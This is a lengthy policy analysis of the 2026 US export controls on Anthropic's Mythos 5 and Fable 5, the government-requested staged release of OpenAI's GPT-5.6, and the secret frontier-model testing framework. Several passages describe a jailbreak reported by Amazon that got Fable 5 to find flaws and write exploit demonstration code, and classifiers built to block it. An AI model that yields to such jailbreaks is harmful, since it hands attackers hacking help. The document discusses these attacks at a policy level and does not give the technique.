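On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the controls. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). An annex to his letter listed more than 100 American companies and agencies. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the license requirements "should circumstances change," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

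| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | A small number of Glasswing partners | General public |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | More than 100 approved US institutions | No customers |
| July 1 | Approved US organizations; talks on adding others | General public worldwide |

Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, which makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than Fable 5's classifiers. The letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again but did not mention Fable 5, so on paper the license requirement still barred them from using the model whose safeguards the company was trying to fix.

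Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. On June 30 Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he said on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests. Lutnick's letter listed commitments by Anthropic, such as looking for security risks and dealing with them proactively, according to DW.

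Anthropic published four commitments of its own the same day:

- It would give government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.
- It would quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and join the vulnerability clearinghouse that the June order had created.
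- It would set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for official testing.
- It would work toward a shared, voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

Some of this continued work that Anthropic was already doing. But the first commitment goes further than the June order because it has no 30-day limit and is not confined to hacking. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Neither side had such a scale on June 12, when they were arguing over how serious the jailbreak was.

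### Was the directive lawful?

Lutnick relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown described in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the 2018 act, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. One export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, in the regulations, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

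Lawyers mainly doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A Fable 5 customer sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Congress would have had little reason to consider the bill if BIS already had that power.

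The deemed-export rule raises a similar problem, because it applies only when a company "releases" technology. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that BIS had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release. The department might reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay rejected this argument because the deemed-export rule does not cover the version of an ordinary program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

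The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but Lutnick's directive extended it to foreigners from every country, including allies. Mayer Brown saw a factual basis for fearing that foreign intelligence services would want the models, but called it "without precedent" to impose a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act sets for emerging technologies. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not require one. His answer leaves open whether an interim control on an emerging technology required one.

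The directive had some defenders. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, set out the case for it in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. On this view, export controls have always covered intangible technology, and if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and "adjudicate the technical merits later." Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority "plausible." He suggested that a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack.

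Rozenshtein wrote on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. In it, Lutnick named the two models as the controlled items and did not mention particular outputs, so the letter did not rest on Rozenshtein's theory. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground." A control on the weights alone would have been easier to defend, but it would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff and hardly any customers.

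No court decided the question. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to overturn the directive. It argued, among other claims, that the government had exceeded its authority under the 2018 act. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. In a commentary on Lutnick's reservation of rights, the firm had also warned that the risk of further controls "has been deferred" and not eliminated (Spencer Fane).

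### Why the June order did not prevent this

Lutnick's directive did not breach the text of the June order. The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to section 3, which covers voluntary testing. Lutnick relied instead on a 2018 statute, which an executive order could not have repealed.

It is harder to reconcile with what the White House had led people to expect. According to a Bloomberg analysis in Insurance Journal, the administration had said it was not creating a licensing regime for AI models and had then "moved to do exactly that." This was literally true for two models for 18 days. Other developers' legal duties did not change, although OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 on June 26 at the government's request.

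The March framework had a similar gap. The White House had asked Congress not to create a new AI regulator but had not proposed limits on the powers that existing agencies already held. Those powers turned out to be stronger than anything in the May draft, which Trump had refused to sign and which would not have let officials block a release. Lutnick used export-control law to get a model withdrawn from the market in under five hours, without publishing a standard or showing the company his evidence.

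The episode also changed what a developer risked by declining the voluntary process. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, questioned whether the government could compel the next frontier company to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

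## Does the government now decide who gets the strongest models?

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 companies. OpenAI had wanted to release the model to everyone, but it limited the release at first because the government asked it to. It also gave officials the names of the customers it had in mind.

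Lutnick had used export-control law against Anthropic, but OpenAI received only a request. In July CNBC reported that the administration planned to keep choosing who gets new frontier models. The White House disputed the report. The administration finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it, so much of the later evidence comes from unnamed sources.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had spent about a month showing GPT-5.6 to officials, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met with the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company thought it might have to release the model in stages, but it did not expect officials to approve each customer or limit the launch to about 20 customers.

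An anonymous source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. On June 24 Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The same day Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would first release the model to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Information, a technology news site, broke the story.

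Axios wrote that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. In April the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to share Mythos more widely, but Anthropic's partners had already been using it for three weeks.

The source said officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that "this is what's happening with models of that caliber." An official had said much the same about Anthropic's models two weeks earlier. Both people spoke anonymously, but they separately described the same standard.

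The yardstick does not explain the timing very well. GPT-5.5 had come close to Mythos Preview in the British tests in April, and OpenAI was selling it to the public. GPT-5.6 came in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described Sol, the strongest, as competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploit-building while producing only about a third as much text. That is an advance on GPT-5.5, but the government's readiness to intervene had probably changed more than the models had.

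OpenAI also tested Sol on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome. The model found bugs and some components of an exploit, but it did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the "Critical" level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules. It conceded that benchmarks cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

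The restriction covered all three versions. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price, so the public could already buy roughly the same performance by using GPT-5.5. If the comparison held for hacking, keeping Terra from the public did little for security. But it may not have held, since OpenAI also reported strong gains for all three versions on a second hacking benchmark when it let them reason for longer.

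### How customers got in

Public accounts agree on the basic procedure. According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI's executives told reporters that the company sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it. The executives could not share details of how the White House made its choices. OpenAI planned to add more customers the following week, including some international partners.

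The accounts differ on how much power the feedback carried. In its public statement, OpenAI wrote of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government." According to The Information, Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period." The Associated Press reported that OpenAI said only customers approved by the administration could use Sol.

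Sharing a name gives officials much less power than requiring their approval, because a company that only informs them can go ahead if they object. Altman's version is probably more accurate, because he was explaining the delay to his own employees, while OpenAI made its public statement when it still needed officials' goodwill for a wider release. But none of these accounts mentions a customer that officials turned down, so they do not show how the government used its power to refuse.

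A hospital chain that wanted GPT-5.6 in the last week of June to check its software for flaws would have had to persuade OpenAI to put it on the list, and officials would have replied to OpenAI. The chain would not have known the officials' criteria, and if they objected, it would have had no published way to respond. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that critics had also complained about the lack of criteria and of an appeal.

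OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. Anthropic risked criminal penalties if it served foreign customers without a license, while nobody has identified a law that OpenAI would have broken by launching as planned. But OpenAI made its decision two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's best models off the market in an afternoon. WIRED judged that working with the government on a launch no longer seemed "all that voluntary."

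### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI agreed to the limits but argued that such a process should not become the "long-term default," because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. Altman was blunter on X, where he began his post with "Bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

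The point about defenders is the most serious of these, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had just made the same argument about Fable 5. The harm depends on how long a restriction lasts and which customers are on the list. A short delay matters less if the first customers include the companies whose software everyone else relies on, but OpenAI and the government did not publish the names, so outsiders could not check whether they did.

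OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution. In the same statement, it said it was combining stronger safeguards with "a phased release" because it was uncertain about Sol's abilities. It had already used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on a single advanced chip to search for universal jailbreaks, and it planned to keep testing with outside experts during the preview. OpenAI would therefore have been somewhat cautious without the request, but Altman's post makes clear that it would not have limited the launch.

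OpenAI wanted a "repeatable process for future model releases." Its executives pointed out that the voluntary framework Trump had ordered on June 2 did not yet exist. It had not existed when Anthropic launched Fable 5 either, but officials had still accused Anthropic of failing to honor the order.

### The "green light"

On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had told OpenAI it could go ahead with a broad launch. CAISI had done more testing, and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. Late that night OpenAI announced that all three versions would go on general release on July 9.

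OpenAI confirmed the account, saying it had received a green light from US government leadership, according to Fortune (2026). On the day of the launch, Altman told CNBC about a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks.

A White House official rejected the whole description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies." The official said that meetings and tests with government experts were voluntary, and cited the June order as barring mandatory licensing. (The relevant clause covers only the order's own section on testing.)

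As far as anyone has shown, the official was right about the law, and OpenAI needed no permit to sell GPT-5.6. Yet the company, which wanted to sell the model, waited 13 days while officials tested it and talked to its executives, and then announced that the officials had cleared it. A developer can be legally free to release a model and still decide that it would be unwise to do so before officials are satisfied.

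The Center for American Progress went too far when it wrote that the green light had formalized the practice of government approval. Nobody had written the practice down, the White House denied that it existed, and the two cases so far had followed different procedures. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, wrote more cautiously that OpenAI had postponed the launch while officials reviewed possible security risks.

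### CNBC's report of July 17

On July 17 CNBC reported a much broader claim from two people familiar with the matter, who said the administration was dictating which companies and entities could get access to new frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. One of them said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for rollouts under Project Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar program for its cybersecurity model. Until then the two developers had chosen those partners themselves.

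A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' AI releases and that developers deal with the government voluntarily. The official added that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies," according to Quartz (2026). The White House had given almost word for word the same answer about GPT-5.6 ten days earlier.

Other outlets stated the claim more firmly than CNBC's evidence supported. The subheading of The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* presented approval of the two partner lists as an existing requirement. Quartz was more careful about attribution but wrote that Fable 5 was still restricted, although Lutnick had lifted the controls on June 30.

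The official's denial was about approval of releases, whereas CNBC's sources were talking about approval of partners. The government could strike names from a developer's partner list without approving any releases. If "scope" includes the choice of partners, the official did contradict the sources, but the quoted reply does not mention partners.

Several earlier events make CNBC's sources believable. The White House had opposed new Glasswing members in April. Lutnick had attached a list of permitted users to his letter of June 26, and OpenAI had submitted a list of its customers the same day. The June order also invites officials to help developers select trusted partners. CNBC's sources went further, saying that such involvement would become a condition of future rollouts. When they spoke, agencies still had two weeks to finish the testing framework, so the sources may have been describing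 a plan that later changed.

Even if CNBC's sources were right, their claim was narrower than some of the headlines, because it concerned organizations that get a model in a restricted rollout. The sources did not describe officials vetting ordinary subscribers, and by July 17 GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 were both on general sale.

That week the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat both of those models on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, who had argued against the first draft of the June order, called the result "concerning" and warned that other countries would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down. His worry applies to any scheme for choosing customers, because keeping an American model from a hostile buyer helps less as that buyer gets comparable models elsewhere.

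### What Gold Eagle is for

CNBC's source also said the approving body would be Gold Eagle, which the White House had announced three days earlier, on July 14.

Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse Trump ordered in June for finding and patching software flaws. According to the law firm Steptoe, its members are the treasury secretary, the national cyber director, the defense and homeland security secretaries, and the heads of the NSA and CISA. The order does not give it the task of approving customers for AI models.

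*White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) does not mention a government power to decide who gets the strongest models. In it, officials promised less duplicated scanning and better information for defenders in government and business. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of "a wartime footing" for patching flaws. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross likewise described a system for coordinating the discovery and patching of flaws.

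The Treasury runs the program with help from other departments, open-source groups and operators of critical infrastructure. The program collects reports of flaws through a platform that officials developed with the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The White House said it was already receiving reports and ranking them.

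Gold Eagle could also come to affect who gets access to models. A senior White House official told reporters, according to CyberScoop, that the program would use closed models from the leading developers, including Mythos, to look for flaws. If a bank and a water utility both wanted to scan their systems with Mythos, the clearinghouse's decision about which scan mattered more could easily affect which of them got the model first. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA also had the job of designing the testing framework, so the same officials would be dealing with both the clearinghouse and model testing.

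This makes the claim plausible, but it is a guess about how the pieces might be connected. The only direct evidence that Gold Eagle is a licensing office is one anonymous source in one news report. The published documents support describing it as a program for fixing software.

### The testing framework

On August 3 a White House official told Axios that the testing framework had been "complete by the deadline" but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirmed that the framework was complete but gave no further details.

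The June order classifies the hacking benchmark and its threshold but not the framework, which many people had expected to read. The official replied that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" something "to everyone" just because it was unclassified.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had commented on a draft. On August 4, White House staff went through the finished version with a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Nvidia staff also took part, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies agreed to the proposed arrangement, though a source said that only a handful had attended.

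People briefed on the meetings described some of the contents to Axios:

- A covered model is closed, meaning that its developer keeps the weights private. It must also have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security.
- Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are outside the framework. An explicit clause adds that nothing in it restricts an open model after release.
- During the 30 days of government access, the models stay in high-security environments. Employees have limited access, and detailed logs record who uses a model.
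- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

If the reported definition of a covered model is accurate, it may be broader than Trump's order, which concerns only hacking ability, because "national security" could include help with biological weapons. It may be narrower in another way, because it exempts open models and the order does not. Axios' sources said the framework did not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk," so a developer who had read it might still not know whether its next model was covered.

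Exempting lower-cost open models from vetting looks odd from a security point of view. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and later add a classifier because the model ran on servers it controlled. A developer cannot recall an open model after people have copied it, so testing it before release matters more. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

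One argument for exempting open models is that an American review would not cover Chinese developers, so it might slow American open models but not their main rivals. Another is that companies with less advanced systems were likely to fall outside the framework anyway, according to Axios' sources. The exemption also suited Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, favors open models and had met Trump and Lutnick the week before the August 4 meeting. Nobody has shown that Huang's meeting influenced the text.

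It is also unclear whose employees would have limited access during the 30 days. A rule covering only officials would protect the developer's secrets, but one covering the developer's own staff would be a much heavier burden, because companies use new models internally before release. Anthropic's staff, for example, had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it.

Officials reportedly encouraged developers to submit models that were as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives a better picture of what customers will get, including its safeguards, but leaves less time to fix problems. A developer that learns of a serious weakness a few days before a planned launch has to either postpone the launch or release the model when the government knows about the weakness. The framework is formally voluntary, but few companies would want to explain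 after an attack why they went ahead with the release.

Involving several offices also creates a problem. For GPT-5.6, two White House offices made the request, Lutnick and Bessent negotiated, and CAISI ran the tests. A developer facing that many officials needs to know whose objection counts. Under the June order, the NSA director decides which models are covered, but the order does not name anyone who can tell a developer that the review is over.

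### Who can read the rules

In September the framework was still private, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objected to the secrecy on competition grounds, because the big developers had read the rules while officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

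The government has obvious reasons to keep the hacking benchmark secret. A published test would show foreign governments what American officials worry about, and developers could train their models to score just under the threshold. These reasons apply less clearly to the rules on confidentiality, the number of days or how officials choose partners. Companies need to know those things to plan a launch, and publishing them would do little to help an attacker.

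The disadvantage is greatest for a new company building a closed model near the frontier. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could suggest changes to a draft and ask officials what they meant. The new company might not learn that its model was covered until late in development. Open-source developers are supposedly exempt, but any who have not seen the text have to rely on press reports for that.

By mid-October, basic facts about the framework were still missing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, lists several, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

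The last of these affects testing as well as diplomacy. Britain's AI Security Institute had carried out the fullest outside tests of Mythos Preview and had helped test the safeguards on Fable 5. If developers could no longer give it models early, both they and the US government would lose some of their best evidence. The European Union declined to comment when Axios asked about the framework in August, and Britain did not reply.

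### The trusted-partner list

The choice of trusted partners most directly determines who gets the strongest models, and the public knows very little about it.

The June order sets no criteria for choosing who gets access. In August neither Axios nor Fortune could find out who was on the list, and it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership in the trusted-partner program as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America," and portrayed people outside the administration as uninformed about it. A place is valuable because early access lets a bank find and fix its own flaws before attackers get a comparable tool, and lets a security company offer its customers something that its competitors cannot.

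This report partly supports CNBC's account from July. By September, companies seem to have thought that the administration, and not only OpenAI or Anthropic, could grant them early access. The report does not establish that the government can veto each partner, or that Gold Eagle keeps the list.

The only list of this kind with clear legal force was the annex to Lutnick's June 26 letter to Anthropic. It listed the institutions that could use Mythos 5, and it had no effect after he dropped the license requirement four days later. A trusted-partner list under the June order would depend on the developer's cooperation. An organization that wanted access but was left off would see little difference between the two.

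### Later releases

GPT-5.6 is the best-documented case because OpenAI talked about it. The June order provides for nondisclosure terms during a review, so outsiders will usually hear of one only if the developer mentions it or someone leaks it. It is therefore hard to tell whether Google, OpenAI and Anthropic put the models they released in the autumn through the finished process.

All three had good reasons to take part. They had helped shape the framework, and each had an agreement with CAISI that allowed testing before release. Anthropic had also promised on June 30 to give the government expanded early access to models with important new national-security abilities. Officials probably saw at least one of the autumn models in advance.

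But a government test doesn't show that a model went through the process in the June order. CAISI was already testing unreleased models before the order, so a developer could truthfully announce that the government had tested its model even if the NSA had never designated it as covered. The announcement also wouldn't reveal whether officials had reviewed the customer list. To show that the GPT-5.6 procedure had become routine, a developer or the government would have to disclose that officials had reviewed a customer list again.

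### How good is the evidence?

The table sorts the main claims by type of evidence. "Documented" means a published government text establishes the claim. "On record" means a company or the White House stated it openly, though the White House often did not name the official who spoke. "Anonymous" means the claim comes from people who described private discussions without authorization to speak for anyone.

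| Claim | Kind of evidence | Where it comes from, and who disputes it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials may help developers choose early partners | Documented | The June order, for developers that take part |
| OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because the government asked | On record | OpenAI |
| OpenAI submitted customers' names and got feedback | On record | OpenAI's executives, in WIRED |
| Officials approved GPT-5.6 customers one by one | Leaked memo, attributed to Altman | The Information; OpenAI's public statement used weaker words |
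| GPT-5.6 drew attention because it was "Mythos-like" | Anonymous | One source in Axios |
| The government cleared the July release | On record | OpenAI, in Fortune; the White House denies giving permission |
| The administration dictates who gets new frontier models | Anonymous | Two people, in CNBC; the White House calls engagement voluntary |
| Glasswing and Daybreak partners need explicit approval | Anonymous | One person, in CNBC; the White House reply did not mention partners |
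| Gold Eagle coordinates the finding and fixing of software flaws | Documented | The White House |
| Gold Eagle will approve access to models | Anonymous | One person, in CNBC; absent from the official description |
| The testing framework was complete by the deadline | On record | An unnamed White House official, in Axios |
| The framework covers only closed, state-of-the-art models | Anonymous | Several people briefed on the meetings, in Axios |

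## Is this licensing, and is it justified?

Critics say the administration now licenses frontier models, while the White House says developers need nobody's permission to release them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on the legal risks of licensing AI, names three American systems that could serve as templates. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs, the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs in stages, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets rules for preventing accidents. A full licensing system of this kind has five marks:

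- A company needs permission before it can go ahead.
- The government punishes companies that go ahead without it.
- A law gives the government this power.
- The government publishes the criteria for its decisions.
- A company can appeal against a refusal.

The need for permission and the threat of punishment burden the company. The legal basis, public criteria and right of appeal protect it from arbitrary treatment.

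### How the three cases compare

| Mark | Mythos Preview, April | Fable 5, June | GPT-5.6, June and July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission needed | Not by law; the White House objected to wider access | Yes, to serve any foreign national | Not by law; OpenAI waited for a "green light" |
| Refusal punished | No penalty announced | Threat of criminal and civil penalties | Unknown, because OpenAI agreed |
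| Law authorizes it | None cited | Export-control law, though lawyers dispute this | None cited |
| Criteria public | No | No | No |
| Appeal | No formal decision to appeal | No published route; Anthropic negotiated | No published route |

In April the White House had only its influence to prevent wider access to Mythos. Shakeel Hashim pointed out in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* that officials had no specific authority to block it and no threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored them, at the risk of worsening a bad relationship. It expanded the program in June. Under a real licensing system, a company could not have done that over the regulator's objection.

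The April case later became less clear. Anthropic added about 50 organizations to those the administration had approved, which may have contributed to the export controls in June. If so, officials had come to see their approval as necessary, but Anthropic had not.

"De facto licensing" is too weak a term for Fable 5, because Anthropic was under a formal license requirement for 18 days. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI read Lutnick's letter before it became public. Bullock (2026) wrote in *BIS’s legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access* that the department treated access to the model as requiring individual export licenses. But the requirement applied to two models from one company, so it was not a licensing system for the industry.

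GPT-5.6 fits the term best, because OpenAI had no known legal duty to wait but did so until officials were satisfied.

People with very different politics have used similar words for the whole pattern. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime" (Kahn 2026, *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*). The conservative think tank AEI wrote of an "ad hoc licensing regime." Rozenshtein said in Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* that export controls "really can create a de facto licensing regime."

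Adam Conner made the fullest version of the argument in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepted that no single step had created a licensing regime but argued that the steps together amounted to one, because the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every later developer. His argument fairly describes the position of a company with a closed model near Mythos's level, but not that of most of the industry. The testing framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, and the public record contains only one launch that a developer delayed at officials' request. The June order was also mild on its own, and the think tank CSIS called it "light-touch" in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

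None of the three cases had public criteria or a published route of appeal. Yet a government can inspect frontier models with less secrecy. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, contrasted the June order with the European Union's AI Act. The Act's published articles allow the EU's AI Office to demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) similarly contrasted the classified American benchmark with the EU's public criteria for classifying risk.

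### Buying time for defenders

Officials have mostly answered their critics by denying that they control releases. The better defense is that some control is necessary.

Hashim argued that models such as Mythos matter to national security and that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy them. He therefore considered government control "not necessarily a bad thing," but thought the White House was exercising it badly. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross gave the most direct official defense of the controls on September 10, saying that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure," according to CyberScoop. OpenAI had objected to the limits on GPT-5.6, but its August 27 *A call for collective action on cyber defense* also described a "limited window" for strengthening defenses.

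There is a serious case for the restrictions. A model that can build exploits helps whoever gets it first, so browser makers, banks and utilities should have it before criminals do. The developer is poorly placed to decide alone how long that head start should be, because it loses sales by waiting and does not pay for most of the damage if an attacker misuses the model. Congress had passed no law on the subject, so officials used the powers and influence they had. The restrictions were also short. Fable 5 was back on sale on July 1, and OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13 days.

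This argument fits GPT-5.6 much better than Fable 5. OpenAI's first partners had GPT-5.6 before the public did, as the argument requires. But Lutnick's directive cut off the Glasswing partners' access to Mythos 5, which they were using for defense, for two weeks. The government also wasn't ready to use the extra time. It launched Gold Eagle on July 14, after both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had gone on general sale.

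Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, made the main factual case against the directive. He organized the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which nearly 150 security leaders had signed by June 16. They accepted that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding flaws and building exploits but said the models were "not uniquely good" at it. Amazon's researchers had asked Fable 5 whether particular pieces of code were insecure, and the signers argued that any model must be able to answer that question to write secure code.

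Stamos told Tech Policy Press that Amazon had got Fable 5 to find individual flaws and write code demonstrating them. Amazon had not, he said, got it to take in an entire program the size of Firefox and search it for flaws, which Mythos does well. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, he added that only the Mythos models could turn that kind of demonstration code into fully autonomous attacks.

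His account is convincing on Fable 5, and Anthropic's later comparison tests support it. It gives less support to the letter's request that the government lift the controls on both models. If only the Mythos models can carry out whole attacks, officials had a reason to care who was using Mythos 5, whatever Amazon had found in Fable 5. But that would have justified checking the list of partners, not banning every foreigner.

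In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Stamos also worried about what developers would learn: "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research." Katie Moussouris, the security expert who had seen Amazon's report, argued that no fix could stop the behavior without making the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic's new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests, which partly supported her argument.

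The signers were open to regulation, but they wanted any rules to rest on scientific tests, come from a democratic rulemaking process, give companies time to fix problems, and go no further than public safety required. The June 12 directive met none of the first three conditions. The government has not published the evidence needed to judge whether it met the fourth.

Even after a well-run delay, hospitals and water utilities will be just as exposed as before if they have not patched their software. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that focusing on keeping models from bad actors could draw money and attention away from upgrading weak systems.

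### China and Kimi K3

David Sacks argued that the delay from an "FDA for AI" could make the United States lose the race with China. "We're only six to nine months ahead," he told Fox Business on June 8 (*Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 gave Sacks a better example on July 16. The Chinese model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It also placed above Claude Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking of text models and cost roughly 40% less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Sacks wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models in advance.

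Kimi K3 shows that the American lead was small, but it is poor evidence that American restrictions were the cause. Moonshot released the model 34 days after Lutnick's letter. According to Nusca (2026), in *What will the White House do about China’s new open weight AI*, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, the values a model learns in training, and was the largest open-weight model anyone had built. Moonshot must therefore have started work on it well before June.

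White House officials also said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's most powerful model, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). If they are right, Kimi K3's release partly supports tighter control, since Moonshot would have caught up by using an American model it could access.

Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that the first benchmarks might overstate how reliably the model would do real work. Moonshot also has far less computing power than American companies. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because it did not have enough computing power to meet demand.

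Dean Ball made a stronger economic argument in *What Should Be Done*, a June 26 essay on his site, Hyperdimensional. In his account, a developer earns back much of a frontier model's enormous cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall, so each week of delay shortens that period. Data center investors were also counting on customers worldwide. Ball wrote that nobody was building $100 billion data centers to serve whichever 100 companies the government would allow.

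If the American lead is six to nine months, OpenAI's 13-day delay used up about 5 to 7% of it, and a full 30-day review would use up 11 to 16%. Those figures assume that the company would otherwise have released the model at once. OpenAI planned to use the preview for further safety testing, so it probably lost less time. An open-ended restriction like the one on Fable 5 is harder for a company to plan around, even if it turns out to be short.

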